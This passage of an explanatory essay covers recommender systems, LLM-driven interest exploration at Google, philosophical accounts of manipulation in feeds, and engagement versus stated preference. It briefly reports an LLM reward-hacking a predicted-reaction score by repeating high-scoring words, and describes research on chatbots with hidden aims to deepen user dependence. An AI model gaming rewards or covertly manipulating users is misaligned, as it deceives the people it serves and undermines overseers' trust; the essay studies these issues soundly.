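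Exploration may also improve later recommendations, even if the person doesn't like the new item. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment with a temporary campaign that, in effect, forced a recommender to explore. The system seems to have learned from users' responses, since its later recommendations matched their tastes better and engagement rose after the campaign ended. The effect on recommendations was clearest among users with moderate earlier exposure. That fits the explanation, because a system has less to learn about people it already has plenty of data on, but the experiment shows the learning only indirectly.

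### Personality as a substitute for history

Trait scores could give the system a basis for suggestions when a new user has no history. They could also indicate how much novelty a person wants.

The largest early test of the first use is by Fernández-Tobías, Braunhofer and colleagues (2016), in *Alleviating the New User Problem in Collaborative Filtering by Exploiting Personality Information*. They took about 5 million Facebook Likes for films, music and books from the myPersonality project, along with the users' Big Five questionnaire scores. Like X's search for posts, their recommender multiplies a user's list of numbers by an item's to get a score. The researchers added further lists for personality:

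predicted liking = item's list · (user's own list + sum of the lists for the user's five trait scores)

The dot stands for this multiplication. The system learns a user's own list from their Likes, so a new user's list contains nothing useful yet. The trait lists come from other people's Likes, so they are useful from the start. If people high in openness tended to like a certain film, the system can suggest it to a newcomer who is high in openness.

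To imitate newcomers, the researchers hid some users' Likes and tried to predict them. For people with no visible Likes, their methods improved precision by 6% to 94%, depending on the domain. The largest gains probably came in large part from a method that also used Likes from another domain, such as predicting someone's taste in films from their taste in music. The researchers report that this method roughly doubled precision for films.

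They also report that novelty, measured as lower popularity, rose by 3% to 40% compared with recommending the most popular items to everyone. The personality formula above, used alone, suggested films, music and books that were 9.5% to 20% less popular than the baseline's. Such items are a little less obvious, but they may not be a new kind of experience, as a lake swim would be for someone who has only ever run.

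Once the system had seen some of a user's Likes, adding personality to the formula no longer brought a significant improvement. This may be one reason large platforms, which have long histories for most of their users, publish so little about traits. A system also cannot infer a newcomer's personality from behaviour it hasn't recorded, so it must either ask them to fill in a questionnaire or import data from elsewhere. If it can import someone's Likes from another service, it may do better to use them directly than to infer personality from them.

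### Personality as a guide to how much novelty

The evidence for showing more unusual things to people who score high on openness is mixed, even though the trait includes a preference for variety.

*Adapting Recommendation Diversity to Openness to Experience* (Tintarev, Dennis and Masthoff, 2013) studied how people would make that adjustment themselves. The researchers asked 120 people to recommend three books to an imaginary friend, Oliver, who had just enjoyed a novel. Some read that Oliver was imaginative and fond of new ideas, others read that he disliked art and abstract discussion, and the rest read no description of him. The participants then chose how far each book should differ from the novel in author, genre and theme. The researchers converted these choices into a score from 0 to 3.

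The average was 1.46 for the open Oliver and 1.41 for the less open one, a gap well within chance. People may have varied the genre more for the open Oliver and the themes more for the less open one, but this was not statistically significant either. Whatever his personality, people started close to the novel and moved away from it, with the average difference rising from 1.18 for the first book to 1.43 for the second and 1.69 for the third. One participant wanted to give Oliver something completely different "to find out whether or not he likes it", which is the same kind of exploration as in the formula. The study shows how people think others should discover books, but it did not test what open readers enjoy.

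In *How Personal Characteristics Shape User Exploration of Diverse Movie Recommendations*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research in which people high in openness or extraversion were more willing to accept varied recommendations. In their own experiment, they gave each of 100 people a list of 12 films, six from genres the person had said they liked and six from other genres. Half the participants discussed the films with one chatbot whose profile closely matched their own. The rest had three chatbots, one similar to them in age and gender, one in film taste and one in personality, and each different from them in the other respects.

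People who used three chatbots found their films more novel than the other group did, although the software selected films for both groups in the same way. How a system presents an unfamiliar item can therefore affect how new it seems. More conscientious people saw the recommendations as more diverse, while more extraverted people saw them as less diverse. The main reported associations do not include openness, the trait most obviously linked to novelty, but with 50 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

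Even if openness predicts an appetite for novelty, an app would need to measure it well. With the accuracy typical of traits inferred from online behaviour, it would put about four in ten people in the wrong half for openness, and so give many adventurous users cautious suggestions. It could instead make a few unusual suggestions and see how the user responds, much as Oliver's friends did.

### Google's 2024 system: one new interest from two old ones

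A system that learns only from its own logs can suggest swimming to Maya if enough runners have watched swimming videos. LLMs are trained on text that covers far more than any platform's users have done, so they may suggest connections that the logs lack. In *LLMs for User Interest Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) used an LLM this way on a short-video platform with billions of users.

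Asking an LLM to choose among billions of videos for every visitor would be far too slow and expensive, so the Google team had it choose among topics. Software first grouped the platform's videos by their sound, images and descriptions into 761 clusters, each with a set of keywords. The system represents a user by two clusters from recent viewing and prompts the LLM for a different one the person might watch next. In the published example, one cluster is about buses and trucks, the other is about tropical fruit, and the new one is about sharks, whales and the underwater world.

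With 761 clusters there are 761 × 761 = 579,121 ordered pairs, including each cluster paired with itself. The team ran the LLM on all of them in advance, which took a few hours, and stored the answers in a table. When someone opens the app, the system samples two videos from their history and looks up that pair of clusters in the table to find the proposed interest. A conventional recommender then picks videos for that person, but only from the new cluster. The LLM receives no information about the individual user, and everyone with the same pair gets the same proposed interest.

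The LLM needed some training to answer in the platform's own categories. The team collected about 250,000 cases in which a user had taken up a new interest and kept ten for each of the 761 clusters. Training on this balanced set made the LLM's suggestions more varied than training on the same number of cases chosen at random, which led it to propose a few interests over and over.

In live tests, the system recommended a higher proportion of topics new to the user than any existing model it was compared with. Users responded about as well to these videos as to those from models that stick to known interests. More people watched videos from a wide range of topics, and watch time and the number of active users also rose. The paper charts these results without giving exact figures.

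Some of the LLM's proposals had no sensible connection to the user's interests. In a follow-up paper, *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) first tried to fix this by training the LLM to maximise a score that predicted users' reactions. The LLM began to use words such as "cat", "BTS" (the Korean pop group) and "toys" constantly because they earned high scores, and the share of its answers in the correct format fell from over 99% to 2%.

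The team then divided the work between two LLMs. One proposes several times as many new interests as the system needs, and the other, trained on how users reacted to earlier proposals, picks the most promising. Users watched more of the resulting recommendations to the end and engaged with more topics. The recommendations became slightly less novel, though they were still more novel than those from the platform's other models. All of these systems face the same trade-off, because a new suggestion is more likely to please people if it is a little more familiar.

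### Google's 2026 system: a persona with room to explore

The persona system that Wang and colleagues described in June 2026 uses a much longer viewing history. It groups the videos a person has watched and gives an LLM a few titles from each group. For each group, the LLM names the underlying interest and proposes three related interests that offer something new. For Maya, a group of trail-running videos might lead to orienteering, mountain photography or open-water swimming. The LLM no longer has to choose from a fixed list of clusters, so it can describe her interests as specifically as language allows.

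A small model learned to do both tasks from examples generated by Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger one. Another LLM compared the two models' proposals and rated the small model's as slightly less creative. A medium-sized model did better, but the team chose the small one because of cost and speed.

At each visit, the system picks one known interest and one exploratory interest at random from the stored persona. A conventional recommender finds videos for both, and these enter the normal ranking with all the other candidates. The random choice keeps the same few interests from being chosen every time and brings back old ones that the platform had neglected.

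The live test ran for over 30 days and compared users who had the personas with users who did not. The main results were:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Watch time | +0.04% |
| Active users | +0.03% |
| Topics people engaged with | +0.04% |
| Users with several lasting topics | +0.03% |

All four changes are tiny, though at least the first three are statistically significant. For someone who watches an hour a day, 0.04% is about a second and a half. Across a billion such people, that would add up to 400,000 hours a day, which explains why a company cares. If the average user engaged with 25 topics, a 0.04% rise would mean one additional topic for every hundred users. Most of the gain in watch time came from light users, whose history gave the existing system less data.

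The gap between the two kinds of interest was much larger. The system showed exploratory videos 40.91% less often than videos from known interests, but people were 13.6% more likely to watch them once shown. Suppose the system shows 1,000 videos from known interests and people watch 100 of them. It would show about 591 from exploratory interests, and people would watch about 67, a third fewer.

If the ranking selected only the best exploratory videos, the next 400 could be worse, and the advantage might shrink. A more reliable test would show a random sample from each group, regardless of rank.

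The experiment also doesn't show how much each kind of interest affected overall watch time, because the users with personas received both. People who watched a video from their persona came back more often afterwards, but they may have been keener users to begin with.

### Why more watching is not proof of a richer life

The 2026 test is good evidence that an LLM can find unfamiliar topics that people will watch. It is weaker evidence of "viewer value", because the live test measured behaviour and the user surveys covered the interests people already had. Wang and colleagues do not report asking anyone whether an exploratory suggestion was worth their time.

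A count of the topics a person engages with doesn't distinguish a new passion from a different way to spend the same evening. For example, moving from cat videos to videos of hydraulic presses crushing things adds a topic to the count. The count also leaves out what the person would otherwise have done with the time. Whether watch time reflects what people value is a separate question.

For suggestions about activities, the measure can even be higher when a suggestion fails than when it works. If Maya watches ten videos about lake swimming on a Sunday morning and stays on the sofa, her watch time and her number of topics both go up. If she watches one and drives to the lake, the app records a short visit.

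## When does a suggestion become manipulation?

A recommender influences people whenever it puts one item above another, and most of this influence is harmless. Manipulation is influence that works by getting round or impairing a person's reasoning. Philosophers disagree about what that involves, and four imaginary cases show where the disagreements lie:

- **Pottery, reason shown.** Owen is shy. His app suggests an evening pottery class and tells him why: he watches ceramics videos, and he ticked a box saying that he prefers small groups.
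- **Pottery, reason hidden.** The studio pays the app to promote the same class. The app shows it to Owen late in the evening, when his behaviour suggests that he is lonely, under the label "Picked for you".
- **Diet videos.** A recommender trained on watch time shows Priya, who is 16, more and more videos about dieting, because she watches them to the end. Nobody at the company chose the subject or knows what she is seeing.
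- **Autoplay.** When a video ends, the app starts another after a five-second countdown. Everyone can see the countdown, and anyone can switch the feature off.

Owen told the app something about his shyness, which is a trait, but the app inferred his loneliness, which is a state, and may have been wrong.

### Persuasion, coercion, deception and nudging

One person can influence another's choice by changing the options or how the other person understands them. Rational persuasion does either openly. A friend might tell Owen that the class has only six students, or offer to pay for it, and leave the decision to him. Coercion removes every acceptable alternative, as when an employer threatens to sack Owen unless he attends, though he would still know why he went. Deception gives him a false belief, for instance that the class is free.

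The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use the term "nudge" for a change in how a choice is arranged that forbids nothing and barely alters the incentives. A cafeteria nudges its customers when it puts salad at eye level, and a feed nudges its users when it picks which video to show first. A company might argue that there is nothing wrong with choosing that video deliberately, since some video has to come first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) answers a similar argument with an example. Passengers on a crowded train are bound to bump into one another, but that doesn't entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes.

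*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) treats manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion, where "persuasion" means any attempt to change beliefs or behaviour. It classes deception as a special case of manipulation, and coercion and nudging as separate from manipulation. The line between nudging and manipulation is the hardest to draw. A surgeon who says that an operation has a 90% survival rate will probably get more patients to agree to it than one who says that 10% of patients die. Both statements are true, and philosophers disagree about whether choosing the more effective one is manipulative.

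### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), the account that critics of technology cite most often, defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Secrecy is central to this definition because people who know about an influence can weigh it, discount it or resist it. If they don't know, the decision feels like their own although someone else has helped to make it. Manipulators usually exploit a weakness, and they are more effective when they target the weaknesses of a particular person.

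On this view, manipulation can even lead to a better decision. Suppose a woman wants to drink less, and her friends secretly arrange for her to come across articles about the calories in alcohol. She stays sober, as she wanted to, but if she found out, she would probably feel that they had managed her.

Sunstein objects that "hidden" is hard to define. Few smokers know the psychology behind the pictures of diseased lungs on cigarette packets, yet nobody would call the pictures covert. Defenders of the account reply that people rely on rough assumptions, for example that health officials want to discourage smoking, and that an influence is hidden when it violates those assumptions. This test works fairly well for recommenders. Most users probably assume that an app shows them what it predicts they will like. Owen doesn't need to know how the app multiplies lists of numbers, but he would be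 surprised to learn that a studio was paying to reach him when he was lonely.

A more serious problem is that some manipulation is obvious to its target. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, borrows the example of a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York. He keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip, even though she can see what he is doing. In another of Klenk's examples, a marketing expert approaching her thirtieth birthday starts to see advertisements for baby products. She knows how the targeting works and tries to ignore the advertisements, but still begins to doubt her plan not to have children.

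Defenders of the hidden-influence account reply that the father has coerced his daughter if she cannot resist the pressure, and has persuaded her with a bad reason if she can. This keeps the theory consistent, but it excludes guilt trips and nagging, which most people would call manipulation.

Klenk also points out an odd consequence of this view. If a car salesman tries to work on a customer's pride and the customer notices, the salesman hasn't manipulated them, even though he would behave the same way with a customer who didn't notice. A government that took this view might teach the public to spot tricks and leave alone the companies that use them.

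### Mistakes

Another approach focuses on the target's mind. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) defines manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for those states. Beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters for the decision. An advertisement would be manipulative in this sense if it were designed to make Owen falsely believe that everyone else his age had a busy social life, and feel excessively ashamed that he did not.

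Whether a suggestion is manipulative can depend on whose standards are used to judge it. Noggle's early account used the influencer's own, by analogy with lying, since a person who repeats a falsehood in good faith is not lying. On this account, an executive who sincerely believed that teenagers benefit from five hours of video a day would not be manipulating them by making them want it. Other philosophers avoid this result by using objective standards or the target's own interests, but they then have to say what a person ought to want, and a video company is not a reliable judge of that.

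The early account had more trouble explaining pressure. A teenager who nags a parent for a new phone can pressure them without creating any false belief or misplaced emotion. In the 2025 book *Manipulation*, Noggle tries to cover such cases by defining manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. The mistake can be a faulty belief or emotion, or it can be akrasia, which means acting against one's own better judgement. Noggle argues that pressure is manipulative when it works through akrasia. That would bring in cases where people watch another video while thinking they ought to go to bed, an experience familiar to many users of video apps.

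The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether this explanation of pressure will convince people. One reason to doubt it is that a parent who buys the phone in exchange for a quiet house may have made a sensible trade. The woman whose friends planted the articles is also a difficult case, because she made no obvious mistake about alcohol. If anything was wrong, it was her friends' method.

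### Carelessness

On Klenk's own account, someone manipulates another person if they use some method to try to get that person to do, think or feel something, without caring whether the method shows the person any reasons for it. Manipulation can be open or secret, and it doesn't have to succeed.

Klenk applies this to notifications from Headspace, a meditation app. A notification is not manipulative if the designers chose it because it reminds users of a reason to meditate. It is manipulative if they chose it to increase engagement and would have used it even if it gave users no reasons at all. The same notification could therefore be innocent in one app and manipulative in another. To tell which, an investigator would need to know how the designers chose between alternatives, which a company's A/B tests and internal messages might show.

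Under Klenk's definition, influencing someone without trying to convey their reasons for acting is manipulation, even if the influencer cares that they have good ones. For example, parents usually believe that a small child has good reason to get dressed, but a parent in a hurry may turn it into a race without trying to convey the reasons. The definition therefore also counts a great deal of ordinary selling as manipulation.

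Klenk accepts this breadth because, on this account, "manipulative" describes how an influence works and does not by itself condemn it. But this means the word no longer signals that something is wrong. If a parent's game and an advertisement aimed at lonely people both qualify, regulators need another test to decide which to worry about. Still, the definition closely fits recommenders trained on engagement. A system that ranks videos by predicted watch time will show Priya whatever she is likely to watch, whether or not it gives her a reason to watch it.

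### Too little reflection

Sunstein's *Manipulation* (2025) begins its discussion of definitions with an experiment on Facebook. For a week in 2012, the company's researchers altered the feeds of 689,003 users without giving them a chance to consider whether they wanted the change. Some users saw fewer posts containing positive words, and others saw fewer containing negative ones. The researchers wanted to know whether this would change the emotions people expressed in their own posts, and it did, though only slightly.

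Sunstein's earlier definition, which Klenk discusses, fits this case well. An influence is manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage a person's "capacity for reflection and deliberation". By this definition, manipulation comes in degrees and need not be secret.

Sunstein's definition depends on what counts as "sufficiently" engaging a person's judgement. People don't need to deliberate before hearing a song, but they should probably think for more than five seconds before borrowing money. Two people might agree on every fact about autoplay and still disagree about whether the countdown gives viewers enough time to think. Sunstein also accepts that tricking a kidnapper to free a hostage could be justified. Critics reply that a justified trick would engage the kidnapper's judgement as much as it should, so the definition would not count it as manipulation, although it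 plainly is.

Klenk adds that many acceptable influences, such as playing cheerful music at a party, are not meant to engage reflection. In the 2025 book, Sunstein doubts that any precise definition can capture the ordinary concept of manipulation, but proposes a legal right against certain forms of it, for which an approximate definition would be enough.

### Can software manipulate without intending to?

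The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm like Priya's recommender. It tries out different content, notifications and layouts, and keeps those that increase some target behaviour. Priya's recommender could find techniques that people would call manipulative if a designer had thought of them, even though it has no intention of misleading her and its engineers have never heard of her.

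People who believe that manipulation requires intent could say that this is a different sort of problem, or that such software manipulates only in a loose sense. Others drop the requirement, and a third group relaxes it and considers the designers rather than the software. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that a person can manipulate through recklessness, by aiming to get others to do something without caring how. A company fits this description if it sets its software to maximise watch time and never checks how the software does so. The company has less excuse once a parent has complained about the diet videos, because someone at the company has then decided to leave the system unchanged.

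Another approach is to look for something like intent in the software's behaviour. Micah Carroll, Alan Chan, Henry Ashton and David Krueger's 2023 paper *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* compares definitions of manipulation by how they treat four factors:

- incentives, meaning whether the system's objective rewards it for changing people
- intent, meaning whether it behaves as though it were trying to change them
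- covertness, meaning whether people are unaware of the influence
- harm, meaning whether the influence leaves them worse off

"Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems" defines a system as manipulative if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a person intentionally and covertly. Because of the words "as if", the definition applies whether or not a recommender has a mind. It doesn't require harm, so it also covers manipulation that benefits its target.

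Engineers could in principle test for intent in this sense. They would need to work out what Priya's recommender would show her if diet videos had no effect on what she watched next month. If it would still show her the videos, it is choosing them because she will watch them now; if not, it is choosing them for the change they cause in her. Whether training gives a system any incentive to cause such changes depends partly on how far ahead the system is trained to optimise.

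This definition may miss some manipulation. A myopic recommender, which considers only the next interaction, gains nothing from making Priya more anxious about her weight over the coming year, but it can still use her existing anxiety night after night.

### The four cases compared

These are the verdicts that the four accounts seem to imply:

| | Hidden influence | Induced mistake | Careless influence | Too little reflection |
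|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pottery, reason shown | No | No, if the reason is true | Only if the app didn't care whether it informed Owen | No |
| Pottery, reason hidden | Yes | Yes, because the label misleads him | Yes | Yes |
| Diet videos | No, because nobody meant to hide anything | Only if unintended mistakes count | Yes, if the company's indifference is enough | Probably |
| Autoplay | No | Only for viewers who carry on against their own judgement | Yes, if the company just wanted longer sessions | To some degree |

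All four count the hidden version of the pottery suggestion as manipulation. The label "Picked for you" encourages Owen to believe that the app chose the class on its merits, and the timing makes him more likely to agree without thinking. A Facebook strategy document described a similar tactic, identifying moments when teenagers felt vulnerable so that advertisers could reach them, though the company denies having done this.

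The open version is a problem for Klenk's definition. Suppose the company shows Owen its reasons only because an A/B test found that people click more often on suggestions with explanations. The explanation is true and helps him decide, but the company would have dropped it if a picture had drawn more clicks. By Klenk's definition, this is manipulation. It seems more natural to say that the company has treated Owen well despite its poor motives.

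The diet videos count as manipulation on some accounts but not on others, because Priya doesn't know why she is seeing them, although nobody is hiding the reason from her. Defenders of the hidden-influence account usually require that someone intends the influence to be hidden. If they relaxed this requirement, accidental influences of every kind would count as manipulation, including the weather's effect on what people buy.

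Autoplay closely resembles Uber's practice of offering drivers their next ride before the current one ends. Defenders of the hidden-influence account have judged that Uber's practice is not clearly manipulative, because drivers can see what is happening even if they feel hurried. Applying Noggle's newer account means asking whether each viewer has made a mistake. A viewer who is enjoying a series and wants the next episode has not, but the countdown helps cause a mistake when someone who meant to stop an hour ago keeps watching.

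The accounts therefore agree most about the crudest case and disagree about the two that most resemble how a feed normally works. A company could use one respectable definition to honestly deny that its autoplay is manipulative, and critics could use another to say, equally correctly, that it is. It is often more useful to ask what exactly is wrong with a feature than whether it counts as manipulation.

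### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Akbulut and colleagues separate two kinds of harm. In their view, manipulation always causes process harm, because it undermines a person's ability to reason and decide, even if everything turns out well. Outcome harm occurs only if the manipulation changes what the person believes or does, and the change is bad for them. When they tested an LLM, they estimated process harm from how often it used manipulative tactics, and used changes in people's beliefs and behaviour as a proxy for outcome harm. More frequent use of these tactics did not reliably coincide with larger changes in belief or behaviour.

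Suppose Owen responds to the hidden advertisement, enjoys the class and makes three friends. He has suffered process harm without outcome harm, so a rule that required serious damage would miss his case. If the diet videos contribute to an eating disorder, Priya suffers severe outcome harm, but a rule that covered only manipulative methods could miss her case, because the accounts disagree about whether anything manipulative took place.

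Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation always does some harm. Shlomo Cohen argues that it isn't even typically bad, since people constantly use small amounts of it to put one another at ease. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a middle position. A woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. The friend seems to have acted rightly on the whole, but an honest way of stopping her would have been better. If so, good results can outweigh the harm of manipulating someone without removing it.

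*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) likewise separates whether an influence is manipulative from whether it is wrong. In one example, a user tells a chatbot that they are lonely and have nobody to talk to. A chatbot with a hidden aim to increase dependence might offer itself as the one place the user can always come to, and mention that it knows the user is introverted. One with a hidden aim to improve the user's wellbeing might give advice that leaves them freer to make their own choices. In the paper's framework, how bad an influence is also depends on how vulnerable the person is, whether the result can be undone, and how much more power one side has. By these standards the diet videos are worse than autoplay, since Priya is young and an eating disorder is much harder to reverse than a late night.

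### When the experience changes the person

To decide whether an influence harmed a person, we have to judge whether it left them worse off. New experiences make this difficult because they can change the standards the person uses to judge.

L. A. Paul's 2014 book *Transformative Experience* describes two ways an experience can transform someone. The experience can teach them what something is like when they could not have found out any other way, as when they taste a fruit unlike any they have eaten. It can also change what they care about. Having a child may do both. Paul's most famous example is an invitation to become a vampire.

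Such experiences don't fit the usual model of rational choice, in which a person estimates how much they would value each outcome and picks the best. People who have never had the experience can't imagine it well enough to estimate its value. If it will also change their preferences, they have to decide whether to go by their current preferences or the ones they would acquire. Asking the vampires doesn't help much, because although they all say they love their new lives, becoming a vampire may be what made them think so.

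A pottery class is a much smaller step and changes nothing important for most people, but it could start a different life for Owen, with a craft he loves and company he had always avoided. If a good suggestion must match what he wanted beforehand, the app should leave him at home with his videos. Applied strictly, that requirement would rule out most of the discoveries people are most grateful for.

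Asking whether he approves afterwards is no better. If the app had instead drawn him, over several months, into a game on which he spent his savings, he might say that he had found his community and that his earlier self was too timid to understand. Influence that changes someone's values thoroughly enough will produce approval, so the most successful manipulators are the most likely to pass this test.

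Paul suggests that people can choose such experiences for the sake of discovery. Owen could ask himself whether he wants to find out what the class is like and who he might become. He can answer that now, without predicting that he will enjoy it. This gives him a reason to accept an honest suggestion, but the same reason would apply equally to the game.

Agnes Callard's 2018 book *Aspiration* is more helpful. It is about people trying to acquire a value they do not yet fully grasp, such as a student who takes a music appreciation class because she senses there is more in classical music than she can hear. She knows her reasons are incomplete, and she may need smaller rewards, such as chocolate, to keep going until she begins to love the music. Callard argues that this is rational, and that the student is partly responsible for the person she becomes because she worked to become that person.

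In the same way, Owen could sign up to meet people while suspecting that he might come to value working with clay for its own sake. The app has given him an opportunity, and what follows depends on his own effort. The game is different if its notifications and rewards keep him playing while he makes little attempt to understand or direct what is happening. But the difference is one of degree, because a game can also demand skill and devotion, and many people drift into worthwhile hobbies without aspiring to anything.

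### Consenting to the process

If neither the earlier nor the later preferences can decide the matter, the test could be how the change came about. Owen can't give informed consent to an experience he can't imagine, but he could consent to the way the app makes suggestions. He would need to know who is making the suggestion and who is paying for it, what the app has inferred about him, what it is trying to increase, and how he can stop it. The open pottery suggestion comes close to meeting these conditions, while the hidden one fails whether or not he would have enjoyed the class.

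Consent of this kind has weaknesses. If he gives it once, for everything, it becomes another page of terms and conditions that nobody reads. If the app asks every time, he will soon tap "yes" without looking. The system may also have shaped his willingness to consent. After a year of gradually more extreme suggestions, each perhaps too small a step to think about, he might happily agree to something that would have alarmed him at the start.

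Disclosure afterwards could provide a second check. *Manipulation in politics and public policy* (2024) proposes a "hypothetical disclosure test" for measuring how manipulative an influence is. A simple version would be to ask whether Owen would still have gone along with the suggestion if he had known the real reason for it. If he has already changed, he could ask himself whether he still approves of the change after learning how it came about. A man who loves pottery may not mind that the studio paid for the first advertisement he saw, but he might feel differently on learning that the app had waited until he was lonely to show it. Disclosure wouldn't catch every case, since a person whose values have changed completely may also approve of the method that changed them.

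It also matters whether he can change his mind. A single class takes one evening, and if he dislikes it he can go back to his videos and enjoy them as before. An app that introduces new things in small, reversible steps, and keeps the alternatives in view, lets him compare the two ways of living while he can still choose either. That protects him better than the company's prediction of what he will one day be glad of, because the company also profits from the result.

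## Does engagement show what people value?

A company could ask its users which videos they were glad to have seen, but it would get few answers. Li, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* that the short-video company Kuaishou shows a one-question survey on about 0.5% of video views, and that people click on fewer than 2% of those surveys. That is less than one answer for every 10,000 views, while every view leaves a record of how long the person watched.

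Engagement data also arrive quickly, and using them to rank a feed keeps people on the service. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports the conclusions of a day-long workshop attended by researchers and staff from seven large platforms. The participants found strong evidence that people spend more time on a platform, and return more often, when it ranks posts by predicted engagement than when it shows the newest first. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram gave some users roughly chronological feeds. Over the next three months, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. People who spend less time in an app see fewer advertisements, so a company has little reason to switch to a chronological feed on its own.

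We can conclude that those users lost something they valued only if people's choices show what they want. Economists call what people choose their revealed preference, and what they say they want their stated preference. They have usually trusted choices more, because someone may claim to love documentaries and never watch one, or may give the answer a researcher seems to hope for. But watching is a weak kind of choice, because with autoplay on, some of Maya's watch time comes from her not getting round to stopping.

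### An impulsive self and a reflective self

A host who sees a guest eat a whole bowl of potato chips may not know whether to refill it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use this example in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* to introduce a mathematical model in which each user has two selves. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is in front of it, while the reflective self thinks ahead. The model treats the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones.

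In the model, each video that Maya watches has a probability p of appealing to her impulsive self. If it does, she goes on to the next one without deciding anything. If it doesn't, her reflective self decides whether to stay. After each video, there is a probability q that the reflective self still wants more. Once it has had enough, further videos are worth nothing to it. A video it wants is worth v on average, and every video takes up time that would be worth W if she spent it on something else. The averages for a session are then

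videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the part with q covers the videos her reflective self wants, and the part with p covers those she watches after that self wants to stop. If the net benefit would be negative, she doesn't open the app.

Suppose that v is 2 and W is 1, so that each wanted video leaves her better off by 1 and each extra video leaves her worse off by 1. With invented values for p and q, five feeds compare as follows:

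| Feed | p | Videos she wants | Extra videos | Total watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| Harder to stop | 0.80 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| More interesting | 0.50 | 13 | 1 | 14 | 12 |
| Much harder to stop | 0.90 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| Hardest to stop | 0.95 | 10 | 19 | 0, because she stays away | 0 |

Both "harder to stop" and "more interesting" raise the average session from 11 videos to 14. A company that looked only at session length would count them as equal improvements, although "harder to stop" cuts Maya's benefit by a third and "more interesting" raises it by a third. If the company kept increasing p for as long as sessions grew, it would stop at about 0.91, where she watches 20 videos and gains nothing. Beyond that point she stops using the app. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why some of the heaviest users of social media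 suddenly delete their accounts.

The company in this model wants to make its users happy, and it harms them because it misreads their behaviour, not out of greed. In the model, a video that is hard to turn off may also be a better video, so gripping content isn't always bad. The model's most debatable assumption is that the reflective self is always right. Someone who plans an evening of lectures and ends up laughing at stand-up comedy may have made a poor plan.

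### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content*, compared the two kinds of preference on Twitter, now X. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users and collected two sets of tweets for each person: the first ten that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown them, and the ten newest from accounts they followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like each one.

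Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets that the ranking chose, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked the political tweets it chose less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Milli and colleagues also found that these political tweets expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations, and made readers angrier. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranking increased the time people spent on the service, so it raised engagement while barely improving stated preference overall and lowering it for political tweets.

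These differences are averages over a single sitting. The participants came from a website for paid online tasks, were younger than Twitter users in general, and had to consider every tweet, including ones they would normally have scrolled past. The audit shows that the ranking served stated preferences poorly, but not whether anyone was worse off a month later.

A more recent study suggests that the answer depends heavily on which behaviour a system learns from. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X in the autumn of 2024, asking them about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring for others, which are distinct from interests and personality traits. An LLM judged which values the posts in each person's feed expressed. People's own values correlated at 0.30 with the values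 in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with the values that the ranking promoted from among those posts.

The posts people liked and reposted mostly fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well. People often reply to argue. According to code Twitter published in 2023, the ranking could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so a user who argued with a post could receive more posts of the same kind. Epstein and colleagues think this probably explains the mismatch between the ranking and people's values, but they have not tested it directly. They recorded likes, reposts and replies from only 149 people. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a repeat of the study Republicans' values matched the ranking very slightly.

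Even the list of accounts a person follows can reflect the algorithm's influence as well as what they want. In an experiment on X by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), the algorithmic feed led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after switching the algorithm off.

### Habit and self-control

People who say they want to use their phones less may not mean it. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment that tested this by observing people's behaviour. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that measured their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

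The researchers offered some of them $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. These people used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group, or 39% less. Six weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps 12 minutes a day less. This is evidence of habit formation, meaning that using something now increases how much a person uses it later.

Other participants got a tool for setting daily limits on each app, which took effect the next day. 89% used it without being paid to, and their app use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. On average, they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks. This is hard to reconcile with the view that time spent shows what people want, because the people who spent time on the apps also chose to limit it.

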